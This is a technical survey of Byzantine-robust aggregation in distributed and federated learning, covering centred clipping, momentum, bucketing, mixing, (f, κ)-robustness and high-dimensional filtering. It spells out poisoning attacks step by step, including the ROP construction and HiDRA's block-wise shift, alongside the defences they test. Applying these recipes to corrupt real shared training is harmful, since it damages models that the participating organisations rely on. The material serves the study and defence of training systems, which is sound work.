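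Karimireddy and colleagues also found a practical weakness in Safeguard, which judges workers by earlier rounds and so accepts a worker's first hostile vector before excluding it. They had four of ten workers send random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸, starting in either round 1 or round 2,000. A single one of these updates ruined the model beyond recovery, while centred clipping withstood the attack easily. This looks like a fault of Safeguard in particular, because a server that keeps records could also limit the length of every update.

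### Momentum with other rules

Centred clipping turned out not to be essential. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, proved that momentum also works with six older rules, for any f below n/2. They require the distance between the rule's output and the average of any n − f inputs to be at most λ times the largest distance between two of those inputs. The coefficient λ depends on the rule. For 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and a large model, their formulas give:

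| Rule | λ |
|---|---|
| Minimum diameter averaging | 0.50 |
| Geometric median | 2.03 |
| Krum (slightly modified) | 2.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.24 |
| Mean around median | 4.47 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5.59 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.25 |

Minimum diameter averaging takes the mean of the most tightly packed subset of n − f vectors. It has the best coefficient, but there are too many subsets to search except in small systems.

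In the proof, momentum brings the honest workers' vectors closer and closer together, so an error of at most λ times their greatest distance also shrinks, even if λ is 5.59. Momentum also removes the failures that occur without attackers, because the median's bias shrinks with the distance between the honest vectors too. But raising β makes the average of the honest momenta lag further behind the current gradient, so the proof uses a β that balances the two effects.

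Farhadkhani and colleagues ran 1,512 experiments, five times each, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the results they highlight, with five Byzantine workers and momentum β = 0.99, the rules covered by the theorem did about as well under all four attacks as averaging did without an attack. Without momentum, some attacks did serious damage, especially the one from Baruch and colleagues. A rule that does not satisfy the theorem's condition did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

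Raising β from 0 to 0.99 protected centred clipping from the attack of Baruch and colleagues but made it much worse against wrong labels, though it did well at β = 0.9. Farhadkhani and colleagues also object that the server needs to know the honest variance to set the radius, and that the proof holds only when fewer than one worker in 9.7 is Byzantine. These are fair criticisms of the theory, but Karimireddy and colleagues had tested the method with a share of Byzantine workers well above that limit.

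The guarantee for momentum does not extend to every kind of training. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) studied a class of problems that includes training two networks against each other. The researchers could prove only that momentum brings the parameters near the solution, and getting closer requires larger batches. They proved convergence to any accuracy for a different method, in which workers recompute one another's gradients at random, but this method requires all workers to draw on the same data.

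### An attack on centred clipping

Özfatura and colleagues observed that earlier attacks start from the average of the current honest vectors, while the server clips around its own previous output. When the server shortens the difference between a malicious vector and that output, it shortens the attack too, and part of what remains points towards the honest average. An attacker can avoid this by starting from the previous output. Any worker that knows the learning rate can calculate that output from the last change in the model.

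Clipping also ignores direction. The server accepts any vector within the radius, even if it points somewhere quite different from the honest ones. The attack, called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), exploits both weaknesses:

1. The attackers mix the server's previous output with the current honest average, in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, to get a target vector.
2. They take a vector of all ones and subtract the part that lies along the target, which leaves a vector at right angles to it.
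3. They scale this vector to length z, normally 1.
4. They add it to the server's previous output, and all send the result.

The vector of ones never changes, and momentum makes the target change slowly, so the attack points in nearly the same direction every round. Each round's output becomes the next round's centre, so the attack pulls the centre off course too.

A simple model shows how far the attackers can move the output. Suppose they always send the centre plus a vector of length τ in a fixed direction, and all honest vectors lie within τ of the centre. The output then settles at a distance of fτ/(n − f) from the honest average, or τ/4 for five attackers out of 25. Making τ very small doesn't solve the problem, because the server then clips the honest vectors as well. Most of what remains of them is noise, so they pull the centre back only weakly. If their noise is independent, the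 displacement in the same example settles at about a quarter of the length of the noise in one honest vector, however small τ is.

Özfatura and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them hostile, all drawing on the same data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a radius of 1 for centred clipping:

| Rule | β | Baruch | Inner product | ROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
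| Centred clipping | 0 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 22.8 |
| | 0.99 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 48.9 |
| Geometric median | 0 | 31.9 | 58.6 | 37.8 |
| | 0.99 | 72.3 | 67.9 | 52.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 49.6 | 85.0 | 60.7 |
| | 0.99 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 65.9 |

With β = 0.99, centred clipping looks almost unaffected by the older attacks, but ROP reduces its accuracy to 48.9%. Momentum brings the honest vectors closer together, which weakens the attack of Baruch and colleagues because that attack scales its shift to their spread. The ROP vector has a fixed length, so it doesn't shrink. As the model predicts, accuracy under ROP without momentum was about the same with a radius of 0.1 (20.3%) as with a radius of 1.

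The attackers in these tests were omniscient, but the attack's success depended little on this. When they used only the server's previous output and not the honest average, accuracy under centred clipping was 40% at β = 0.9 and 57% at β = 0.99, compared with 46% and 49% under the standard version of the attack.

Checking the angle of each vector might make matters worse. At β = 0.9 and a radius of 1, the hostile vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the server's previous output, compared with only 0.07 for the honest average, so a check for unusual directions would have flagged the honest workers first.

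Five attackers out of 25 are twice as many as the centred clipping theorem allows, but two are within its limit. With two attackers and a radius of 1, accuracy under ROP was 45% without momentum and about 80% at β = 0.99. Under every other attack tested at β = 0.99, it was at least 85%. A single attacker reduced accuracy to 60% without momentum but had almost no effect at β = 0.99. These results don't contradict the theorem, given its large constants, and they show that momentum still gives substantial protection when there are few attackers.

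Özfatura and colleagues proposed a repair that makes the centre harder to predict. Their server sorts the workers by how closely their vectors align with the centre and divides them into clusters. It forms small groups by taking one worker at random from each cluster. It clips the average of one group, moves the centre to the result, and repeats this from the new centre with the next group. Attackers who aim at the old centre therefore miss the centres that the server uses for most groups.

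On CIFAR-10, with groups of three and β = 0.9, this version was nearly as accurate under attack as without one. But ROP was designed for a centre that stays fixed during a round, and Özfatura and colleagues did not test an attack designed for a centre that moves. They acknowledge that the method becomes less robust when hostile workers fall into several clusters, since a group may then contain more than one of them. An attacker who knows how the server sorts the workers could try to cause this by varying the angles of its vectors.

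## 2020 to 2023: Workers with different data and a common measure of robustness

Worker momentum helps because noise changes from round to round, so averaging over many rounds removes most of it, but differences between workers' data remain. If one hospital treats mostly children, its gradients differ from the other hospitals' in every round, and averaging a thousand of them does not remove the difference. A rule that favors the majority may exclude that hospital's gradients, and the server cannot distinguish the hospital from an attacker who sends the same vectors.

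### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Suppose 13 of 25 honest workers hold data that give the gradient 1, and the other 12 hold data that give −1. The mean is 0.04, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all output 1. Unlike in the similar example with random values, the errors don't cancel over many rounds, because the same 13 workers are always in the majority. Larger batches don't help either, because the gradients contain no noise.

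*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* measured this cost on MNIST with 20 workers, all honest. Each class had only a fraction as many examples as the one before. A separate experiment, with balanced classes, introduced an attack called mimic, in which five of 25 workers copy everything that one honest worker sends. A filter cannot catch them, since every vector the server receives is one that an honest worker also sent. Test accuracy in per cent was:

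| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | Mimic, similar data | Mimic, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

When nobody attacked, robust rules lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point if workers had similar data. With different data, the median lowered it by 18 points, because the model again learned only the largest classes. The Mimic attack hardly affects averaging, where the attackers' copies of one worker's vector raise that worker's weight from 5% to 24%, but it badly damages rules based on finding a typical vector.

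Centred clipping lost almost no accuracy in either experiment. Its radius was 10/(1 − β), where β is the momentum constant. This is at least 10, so, as in the 2021 tests, clipping probably left most honest gradients unchanged.

### Two worlds that look the same to the server

A short argument shows that heterogeneity limits every algorithm, however clever. Take 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and a model with one parameter θ. The server sees workers 1 to 5 behave as if their loss were ½(θ − z)², which is smallest at z. Workers 6 to 25 behave as if theirs were ½θ², which is smallest at 0. Two explanations fit:

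- In world A, workers 1 to 5 are Byzantine and have invented their data. The honest workers' average loss is smallest at θ = 0.
- In world B, workers 1 to 5 are honest and have unusual data, while workers 6 to 10 are Byzantine and imitate the majority. Five of the 20 honest workers want z and fifteen want 0, so the honest average loss is smallest at z/4.

Every worker sends the same messages in both worlds in every round, so the server must reach the same θ in both. Any θ lies at least z/8 from one of the two minima. A similar argument from 2021 didn't cover worker momentum, but this one does because each worker's whole history is also the same in both worlds.

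To express the result in general terms, let G² be an upper bound on the heterogeneity, the average squared distance between an honest worker's exact gradient and the honest average. In world B it is

$$G^2 = \frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}\, z^2 ,$$

and the two minima lie $\frac{f}{n-f}z$ apart. For these losses, the length of the gradient equals the distance from the minimum. In at least one world, the squared gradient at the final θ is therefore at least

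$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(\frac{f}{n-f}\Big)^2 z^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2 .$$

With 25 workers and f = 5, that is G²/12. More rounds and larger batches cannot lower it, and neither can more workers if the Byzantine share stays the same. This version of the proof comes from *Fixing by Mixing*. The earlier one in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* has no Byzantine workers at all in one of its worlds, and it gives a floor of the same order, (f/n)G². (Its constant for the loss, as printed, is twice what the argument supports.)

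The Byzantine workers in this argument follow the protocol but use false data, so the lower bound also holds against attackers who can only poison data.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

No rule can achieve an error below the lower bound, but the older rules had errors far above it. Both of the main fixes average some of the vectors before applying the aggregation rule, so that no single worker's data can dominate.

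Bucketing has three steps:

1. The server shuffles the n vectors at random and divides them into buckets of s.
2. It averages each bucket.
3. It applies the aggregation rule to the bucket averages.

The averages of buckets of s honest vectors lie closer together than the vectors themselves, with 1/s of the variance on average. But one Byzantine vector corrupts its whole bucket, so the Byzantine share can grow by a factor of s. If the aggregation rule tolerates a Byzantine share of just under half, buckets of two may reduce the tolerated share to a quarter.

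Nearest-neighbour mixing is deterministic. For each worker i, the server finds the n − f vectors closest to $g_i$, counting $g_i$ itself, and replaces $g_i$ with their average. It then applies the aggregation rule to the n mixed vectors. Each average includes at most f Byzantine vectors, and a Byzantine vector enters an honest worker's average only if it is closer to that worker's vector than the honest vector it displaces. Like Krum, the procedure takes on the order of n²d operations.

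Suppose there are eight honest workers and two hostile ones. Four of the honest workers send 1 and the other four send −1, so the honest mean is 0. The server aggregates with the median, using f = 2 and buckets of two.

| Hostile workers send | Median alone | Bucketing, then median | Mixing, then median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 in 20 of 21 shuffles, otherwise 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 in 46% of shuffles, otherwise 1 | 0 |
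| 2.9 | 1 | 0 in 46% of shuffles, otherwise about 1 | 0.98 |

Bucketing nearly always cancels the mimic attack in the first row, because most buckets contain a 1 and a −1. It does worse against large values, which usually corrupt two of the five buckets. Mixing removes large values completely, because the eight honest workers are then one another's nearest neighbours and their averages are all 0. But hostile values of 2.9 are slightly closer to the workers at 1 than the workers at −1 are, so they replace two of the −1s in the averages of the workers at 1. The output is then almost as wrong as with the median alone. An attacker who knows about the mixing can therefore exploit the gap between two honest groups.

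With buckets of two, the median's accuracy in the MNIST experiment without attackers rose from 80.4% to 95.6%, and the geometric median's from 82.6% to 97.3%. Under the mimic attack, the geometric median's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 91.2%, but Krum's reached only 53.2%. The theorem for Krum with bucketing requires fewer than a quarter of the buckets to be corrupt, and in this experiment up to five of the 13 buckets could be corrupt.

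*Fixing by Mixing* compared the two methods on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. The ten digits were split very unevenly among the workers, and all honest workers used momentum. The table gives each method's accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. Averaging reached 98.0% without an attack.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
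| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing gave the best worst-case result for every rule, but it did not give the best result against every attack. Against the attack of Baruch and colleagues, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% after mixing. Against reversed gradients, it reached 91.3% after bucketing and 86.3% after mixing.

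Bucketing performed poorly partly because it shuffles workers at random. Some shuffles put similar workers in the same bucket, which leaves the heterogeneity unchanged, or spread the Byzantine vectors over as many buckets as possible. Attacks do most of their damage in those rounds. The experiments tuned the strength of the Baruch and inner product attacks, but none of the five attacks was designed to exploit mixing in the way the value of 2.9 does in the example.

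### (f, κ)-robustness

*Fixing by Mixing* also introduced the measure that most later theory uses. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

$$\|F(g_1,\ldots,g_n) - \bar g_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i - \bar g_S\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar g_S$ is the average over S. The set S stands for the honest workers. The server doesn't know who they are, so the inequality must hold for every possible choice. On the right is the variance within S, and the robustness coefficient κ says how many times that variance the squared error can reach. The definition makes no assumption about how the vectors arise, so it treats noise and heterogeneity alike. Plain averaging has no finite κ.

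No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). To see this for n = 25 and f = 5, suppose 20 workers send 0 and five send 1. The 20 zeros might be the honest vectors, and since their variance is zero, the output must be 0. But the honest workers might be the five that sent 1 and fifteen of the others. Their mean is 1/4 and their variance is 3/16, so the output's squared error is 1/16, a third of the variance, and κ must be at least 1/3.

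The same example shows that the definition forces some error even without an attack. If all 25 workers are honest, the true mean is 0.2, but every rule with a finite κ must output 0. Up to f honest workers who disagree with an otherwise unanimous group have no influence on the output. Centred clipping with a wide fixed radius would output 0.2, but only because it is not (f, κ)-robust for that radius.

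For the trimmed mean, *Fixing by Mixing* proved κ ≤ 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², which has the same order as the lower bound unless f is close to n/2. The bound for both the geometric and the coordinate-wise median is 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)². Neither bound grows with the number of parameters, unlike the earlier bounds for the coordinate-wise rules.

### The optimal coefficient and Multi-Krum

A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for one κ is also robust for every larger κ, so a published κ may be much larger than necessary. In February 2026 Bareilles and colleagues therefore defined the optimal coefficient κ* as the smallest κ for which the inequality always holds. Equivalently, κ* is the worst ratio of squared error to honest variance over all inputs and all choices of S. Any example gives a lower bound on κ*, but an upper bound needs a proof that covers every input.

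They used it to give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its introduction. If Multi-Krum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, then

$$\kappa^* \;\le\; \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\ \Big(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac{f}{m}\Big)^2\right\}.$$

This inequality is reversed in their Theorem 1. For 25 workers and f = 5, the bound stays at Krum's value of 7.8 until m reaches 13, then falls to 4.4 at m = 20, which is the m = n − f setting that practitioners use.

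The lower bounds come from small examples. In the Krum example, twelve workers send 1 and thirteen send 0, and Krum outputs 0. If the honest workers are the twelve that sent 1 and eight of the others, their mean is 0.6 and their variance is 0.24, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.36/0.24 = 1.5. In the Multi-Krum example, five workers send −1, fifteen send 0 and five send slightly less than 1. Multi-Krum discards the five at −1 and outputs about 0.25. If the five near 1 are the Byzantine workers, the honest mean is −0.25 and the ratio is about 1.33.

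| Rule, for n = 25 and f = 5 | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 20 | 1.33 | 4.4 |
| Geometric and coordinate-wise median | 1 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 1.5 | 7.8 |

The ranges for Krum and Multi-Krum overlap, so the theory does not yet prove that Multi-Krum is more robust for these numbers, although it usually does better in experiments.

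Mixing before the rule changes its coefficient from κ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1) .$$

Mixing reduces the median's bound from 4.2 to 0.8 with 100 workers and f = 2, but raises it from 7.1 to 16.2 with 25 workers and f = 5. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that mixing improves the guarantee only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. The MNIST experiment in which mixing helped a great deal had four Byzantine workers out of 17, which is above this limit, so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement.

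### Fewer than half can be too many

The bound G² on heterogeneity has to hold for every setting of the parameters, and it often cannot. Suppose one worker's loss is ½θ² and another's is constant. Their gradients are θ and 0, with variance θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used a more flexible condition, in which the variance among honest workers' exact gradients is at most

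$$G^2 + B^2\,\|g\|^2 ,$$

where g is the average honest gradient. In the example g is θ/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

They proved that no algorithm can give any guarantee under this condition unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

This limit is the familiar one half when B = 0, one third when B = 1, and one fifth when B² = 3.

The proof is another two-world argument, again with 25 workers. Five have the loss ½(θ − z)², five have ½θ², and the other fifteen have losses that are almost flat. The honest minimum is close to z if the second group is Byzantine, and close to 0 if the first group is. In effect, the server has to choose between two groups of five without knowing which is honest, and z can be arbitrarily large. When the first group is honest, the 20 honest gradients consist of five equal to θ − z and fifteen close to zero. Their variance is about three times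 their squared average, so the condition permits this case once B² reaches 3. For general n and f, the threshold is (n − 2f)/f, which is the limit above.

Below the limit, the floor on the squared gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{4}\,\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

With five Byzantine workers out of 25, it rises from G²/12 at B = 0 to G²/4 at B² = 2, and grows without bound as B² approaches 3.

Allouah and colleagues also trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. The server mixed the vectors and then used Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. This fits the theorem with B² = 2, but the theorem concerns the hardest problem the condition allows, so another rule might have worked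 on this one.

The floor disappears when G is zero, which means that one setting of the parameters minimises every honest worker's loss. A model with enough parameters to fit all the workers' data comes close to this. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* proved that training converges to the exact optimum when G is zero. The proof needs B² to be below 1/(60cf/n), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. If c is 1 and a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, a typical honest gradient can differ from the average honest gradient by at most 29% of the average's length. The paper describes the assumption as typical of realistic settings, which seems optimistic for workers who each hold data for only one digit.

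### What a small κ promises

For a server that receives exact gradients and uses an (f, κ)-robust rule, Allouah and colleagues proved that the squared gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} \;+\; \frac{2L\,\Delta_0}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T} ,$$

provided κB² is below 1. Here $\Delta_0$ is how far the starting loss lies above the minimum, and L limits how fast the gradient can change. The second term vanishes with more rounds and the first remains. A smaller κ thus lowers the final error, allows more heterogeneity and makes the guaranteed progress faster. If κ equalled f/(n − 2f), the first term would be only four times the unavoidable floor, and the rule would tolerate every share of Byzantine workers that any algorithm can. Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that achieves this.

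The guarantee holds against every attack, including one tailored to the rule by an attacker who sees all the honest vectors. It also improves on the 2017 theorem for Krum. An update always points less than 90° away from the honest average if that average is longer than √κ times the standard deviation of a whole honest vector. For 25 workers and f = 5, √κ is at most 2.8 for the adapted Krum and 2.1 for Multi-Krum, while the corresponding factor in the original theorem is 11.3.

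But κ only measures the error relative to the honest variance, which can be large. In the earlier example with a million parameters and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, an honest vector lies about 100 from the true gradient. Even the lowest possible κ of 0.33 then permits an error of about 58. The number of parameters still matters when the formula for κ doesn't contain d, because the variance depends on it.

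A smaller bound on κ also doesn't mean higher accuracy in a given experiment. For the 17 workers in the MNIST comparison, the proven bound is 3.9 for the trimmed mean and 8.3 for the geometric median, yet the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy was 27.5% and the geometric median's was 57.9%. κ describes the worst inputs that could occur in a single round, which training may never produce. It doesn't show whose data the error affects, so the model may be useless to a hospital with unusual patients even though the average error is within the guarantee.

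### Rules designed for different data

Wang and colleagues returned to centred clipping and proved that it tolerates any Byzantine share below one half, where the 2021 theorem had stopped at about a tenth. They bounded its coefficient at

$$\kappa = \frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{f}{n},$$

which is 4 when a fifth of the workers are Byzantine. For this, the server has to set the clipping radius from the honest variance and its own current error, and it knows neither.

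They also found that clipping leaves a bias, because a vector outside the radius still shifts the average as much as one at the radius. With the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −9.2 again and a radius of 0.5, repeating the clipping step until the output stops changing gives 0.925, although the honest mean is 1.05. Their new rule counts the difference between the current output and any vector outside the radius as zero. Starting from 1.0, the output moves to 1.04 and then settles at 1.05.

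The improvement depends on the hostile value being far from the starting point. If the hostile worker sends 0.5 instead of −9.2, its value is exactly one radius from the starting point of 1.0. The new rule then counts it in full and settles at 0.94. An attacker who can predict the radius and the starting point can therefore shift the new rule's result almost as far as the old one's in this example. Wang and colleagues report that their rule did better than its competitors in most tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also found that it stays robust if the server always assumes that about half the workers are Byzantine, so the server does not need an accurate value of f.

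Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, try to reduce the heterogeneity itself. Their method for honest workers, DRAG, keeps a running average r of past global updates as a reference direction. Each worker turns its update $g_i$ towards r before sending it:

$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,g_i + \lambda_i\,\frac{\|g_i\|}{\|r\|}\,r , \qquad \lambda_i = c\,\big(1-\cos(g_i, r)\big) .$$

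The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. An update that points along r does not change. With c = 0.5, an update at right angles to r becomes an equal mixture of its own direction and the reference. The correction makes honest updates more alike and speeds up training, but it also weakens the influence of whatever is distinctive about a worker's data.

DRAG does not protect against attackers, because they can skip the correction. For that case, Xiao and colleagues have a second version, in which the server computes the reference direction from a small data set it has checked. The two-world argument does not apply to this server, because its own data are evidence about which group of workers is honest.

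## 2023 and 2024: Estimators for very high dimension and the attack on them

Even a small robustness coefficient κ permits a large error in a big model, because κ multiplies the variance of the whole vector, which can grow with the number of parameters d. The variance along a single direction need not grow with d. If the noise is independent with variance σ² in each coordinate, its component along any direction also has variance σ². The Tukey median, a long-known estimator, has an error that depends only on the largest variance in any one direction, but the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in d. From 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues developed much faster methods with a similar guarantee. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied these methods to federated learning.

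### Filtering step by step

Suppose 100 workers train a model with 10,000 parameters, and the noise in honest workers' gradients is independent with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Twenty hostile workers all send the true gradient shifted by 0.5σ in every coordinate. In any one coordinate, about 31% of the honest values are shifted even farther in the same direction, so the hostile value looks ordinary.

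Each vector's component along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates rise equally, is the sum of its coordinates divided by √10,000 = 100. Honest noise mostly cancels in the sum, leaving this component with a standard deviation of σ. The hostile shifts add up to 10,000 × 0.5σ/100 = 50σ. They raise the variance along the diagonal to about 400σ², while the variance in each coordinate stays below σ².

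The server doesn't know which direction the attackers chose. Like the divide-and-conquer defence (DnC) of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, it can look for the direction in which the received vectors vary most. This is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix, a d × d table of the variances and covariances of the coordinates. Filtering works as follows:

1. The server computes the mean of the vectors and the direction of greatest variance.
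2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold ξ, it outputs the mean and stops.
3. Otherwise, it measures each vector's squared distance from the mean along that direction and reduces the vector's weight in proportion. The farthest vector loses all its weight.
4. It repeats the procedure with the new weights, up to 2f times.

In the example, the mean lies at 10σ along the diagonal. The hostile vectors are 40σ from the mean and the honest ones are about 10σ from it. One round therefore removes the hostile vectors completely and reduces the weight of the honest ones by about a sixteenth.

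Recomputing the direction after removing vectors matters because attackers can use several directions. DnC never does this. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) exploited the omission in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* by placing one hostile vector very far away and the rest closer, in a perpendicular direction. DnC removed the first vector and missed the others. On 1,000 coordinates of CIFAR10 gradients, DnC's error kept growing as the attackers moved their vectors farther out.

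### The guarantee and the number of workers

Let δ = f/n be the hostile share. If the hostile vectors lie at a distance D from the honest mean, they alone create a variance of δ(1 − δ)D² along that direction. When the filter stops, this is at most ξ, so the attackers have moved the mean by at most

$$\delta D \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\delta\,\xi}{1-\delta}} .$$

The full proof also accounts for the honest weight that the filter removed, which adds an error of similar order. With δ = 0.2 and ξ = √20 σ², the bound is about 1.1σ for the whole vector, regardless of the number of parameters. The best attack on the trimmed mean shifts every coordinate by about 0.42σ, which moves the whole vector a total distance of about 420σ for a million parameters.

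The guarantee holds only if removing a small share of the honest vectors does not move their mean much. It also requires the server to know the approximate variance of the honest vectors, because the server sets ξ to between √20 and 9 times that variance.

The number of workers matters even more. A hundred vectors in a million dimensions vary by about 10,000σ² in some direction purely by chance. A server that doesn't want to discard honest workers must set ξ above that, and the bound rises from 1.1σ to about 107σ. For strongly convex losses, Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an error in the final parameters below the order of

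$$\sigma\sqrt{\delta + \frac{d}{n}} ,$$

and their best version of filtering comes within a logarithmic factor of this. The attackers' term δ exceeds the sampling term d/n only if there are more hostile workers than parameters. For the coordinate-wise rules, the worst-case error is of order σ√(δd). Constants aside, a better estimator can therefore improve on them by a factor of at most about √f, or 4.5 for 20 hostile workers. That is a useful gain, but far from the factor of √d that the phrase "dimension-independent" suggests.

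### Why implementations use blocks

For a model with a million parameters, the covariance matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The time needed to find its leading eigenvector exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, so each round of filtering would take nearly five years for a million. Practical versions therefore split the parameters into blocks of about 1,000, filter each block separately and join the results.

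With few workers, the server could find the same direction without the large matrix or the blocks, using an n × n table of inner products between the workers' deviations from the mean. This takes on the order of n²d operations, like Krum. For 100 workers, it is roughly a hundredth of the work of computing eigenvectors exactly in blocks of 1,000.

### The attack on the block-wise version

Choudhary and colleagues called their attack HiDRA. In each block, all the hostile workers start from the honest mean and subtract a multiple of it, which pulls the average towards zero or past it. They choose the largest multiple that keeps the variance at the threshold, so the filter removes nothing and the server in effect takes a plain average. If λ is the largest honest variance in any direction of the block, the attack moves the block's mean by about

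$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta\,(\xi-\lambda)}{\delta+(1-\delta)^2}} ,$$

or 0.91√λ for δ = 0.2 and ξ = √20 λ. The squared errors of the blocks add up, so 1,000 blocks give a total of about 29√λ. The error again grows like √d, as it does for the median and the trimmed mean.

With unlimited workers, splitting a million parameters into 1,000 blocks makes the error 32 times as large. With 100 workers, sampling noise raises λ to about 17σ² in a block and about 10,200σ² in the whole vector. If the server sets its thresholds to match these values, the same attack causes an error of about 120σ with blocks and 92σ without them. Most of the error the attackers can cause then comes from having so few workers for so many parameters.

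The experiments used 100 workers, 20 of them hostile, with all data from the same source. Besides filtering, they tested No-Regret, a related method that reduces weights more gently. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 320,000 | 320,000 | 1.7 million |
| Filtering, attackers see honest updates | 87 | 70 | 62 |
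| Filtering, attackers see only their own | 86 | 65 | 26 |
| No-Regret, attackers see honest updates | 87 | 70 | – |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than five points. Five hostile workers out of 100 were enough to lower accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74 points. The measured error closely matched the formula and grew as √d.

The server used one fixed threshold for every block and round, based on an estimated honest variance of 10⁻⁵. Wherever the real variance was smaller, the attackers could deviate further than a well-chosen threshold would have allowed. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the attack would still work because any threshold must stay proportional to the honest variance. They are right about the growth with √d, but the loss of accuracy might have been smaller with a better threshold. The reviewers also noted that the experiments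 covered only one type of network. A server could easily detect this attack because all the hostile vectors are identical, though its designers did not intend it to be stealthy.

They also argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental. They construct a family of inputs for which the output of a strong robust estimator can be used to find the direction of greatest variance with little extra computation. Such an estimator therefore cannot be much faster than the best method for finding that direction. But the best running time they quote for these inputs is the smaller of n²d and d³, and n²d is quite practical for 100 workers, so the theorem is a serious obstacle only when the number of vectors is also very large.

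### Filtering without blocks

Two of the same researchers soon helped develop a method that does not split gradients into blocks. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RandEigen, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it while nearly preserving distances. For a model with 260,000 parameters, about 1,250 numbers per worker are enough. The server finds the direction in which the short vectors vary most and removes the full gradients whose short vectors are outliers in that direction. It stops when the largest variance barely changes from one round to the next, so it needs no variance threshold.

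RandEigen took two to three seconds per training step on the image tasks, compared with 31 to 42 seconds for the block-wise methods. Under HiDRA with 20% hostile workers, accuracy in per cent was:

| Task | RandEigen | Filtering in blocks | No-Regret in blocks | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.8 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 |
| Sentiment analysis with BERT | 92.7 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 44.8 |

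Without attackers, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most about two points.

Lee and colleagues describe HiDRA as adaptive, but it adapts to blocks and fixed thresholds, which RandEigen does not use. They did not test an attack on the new stopping rule. Their guarantee is also weak. It limits the error to √20(2/δ + 2) times the honest standard deviation in the worst direction, which is 116 times for one hostile worker in twelve and about 900 times for one in a hundred. The bound grows as attackers become rarer, so it cannot be close to the actual error.

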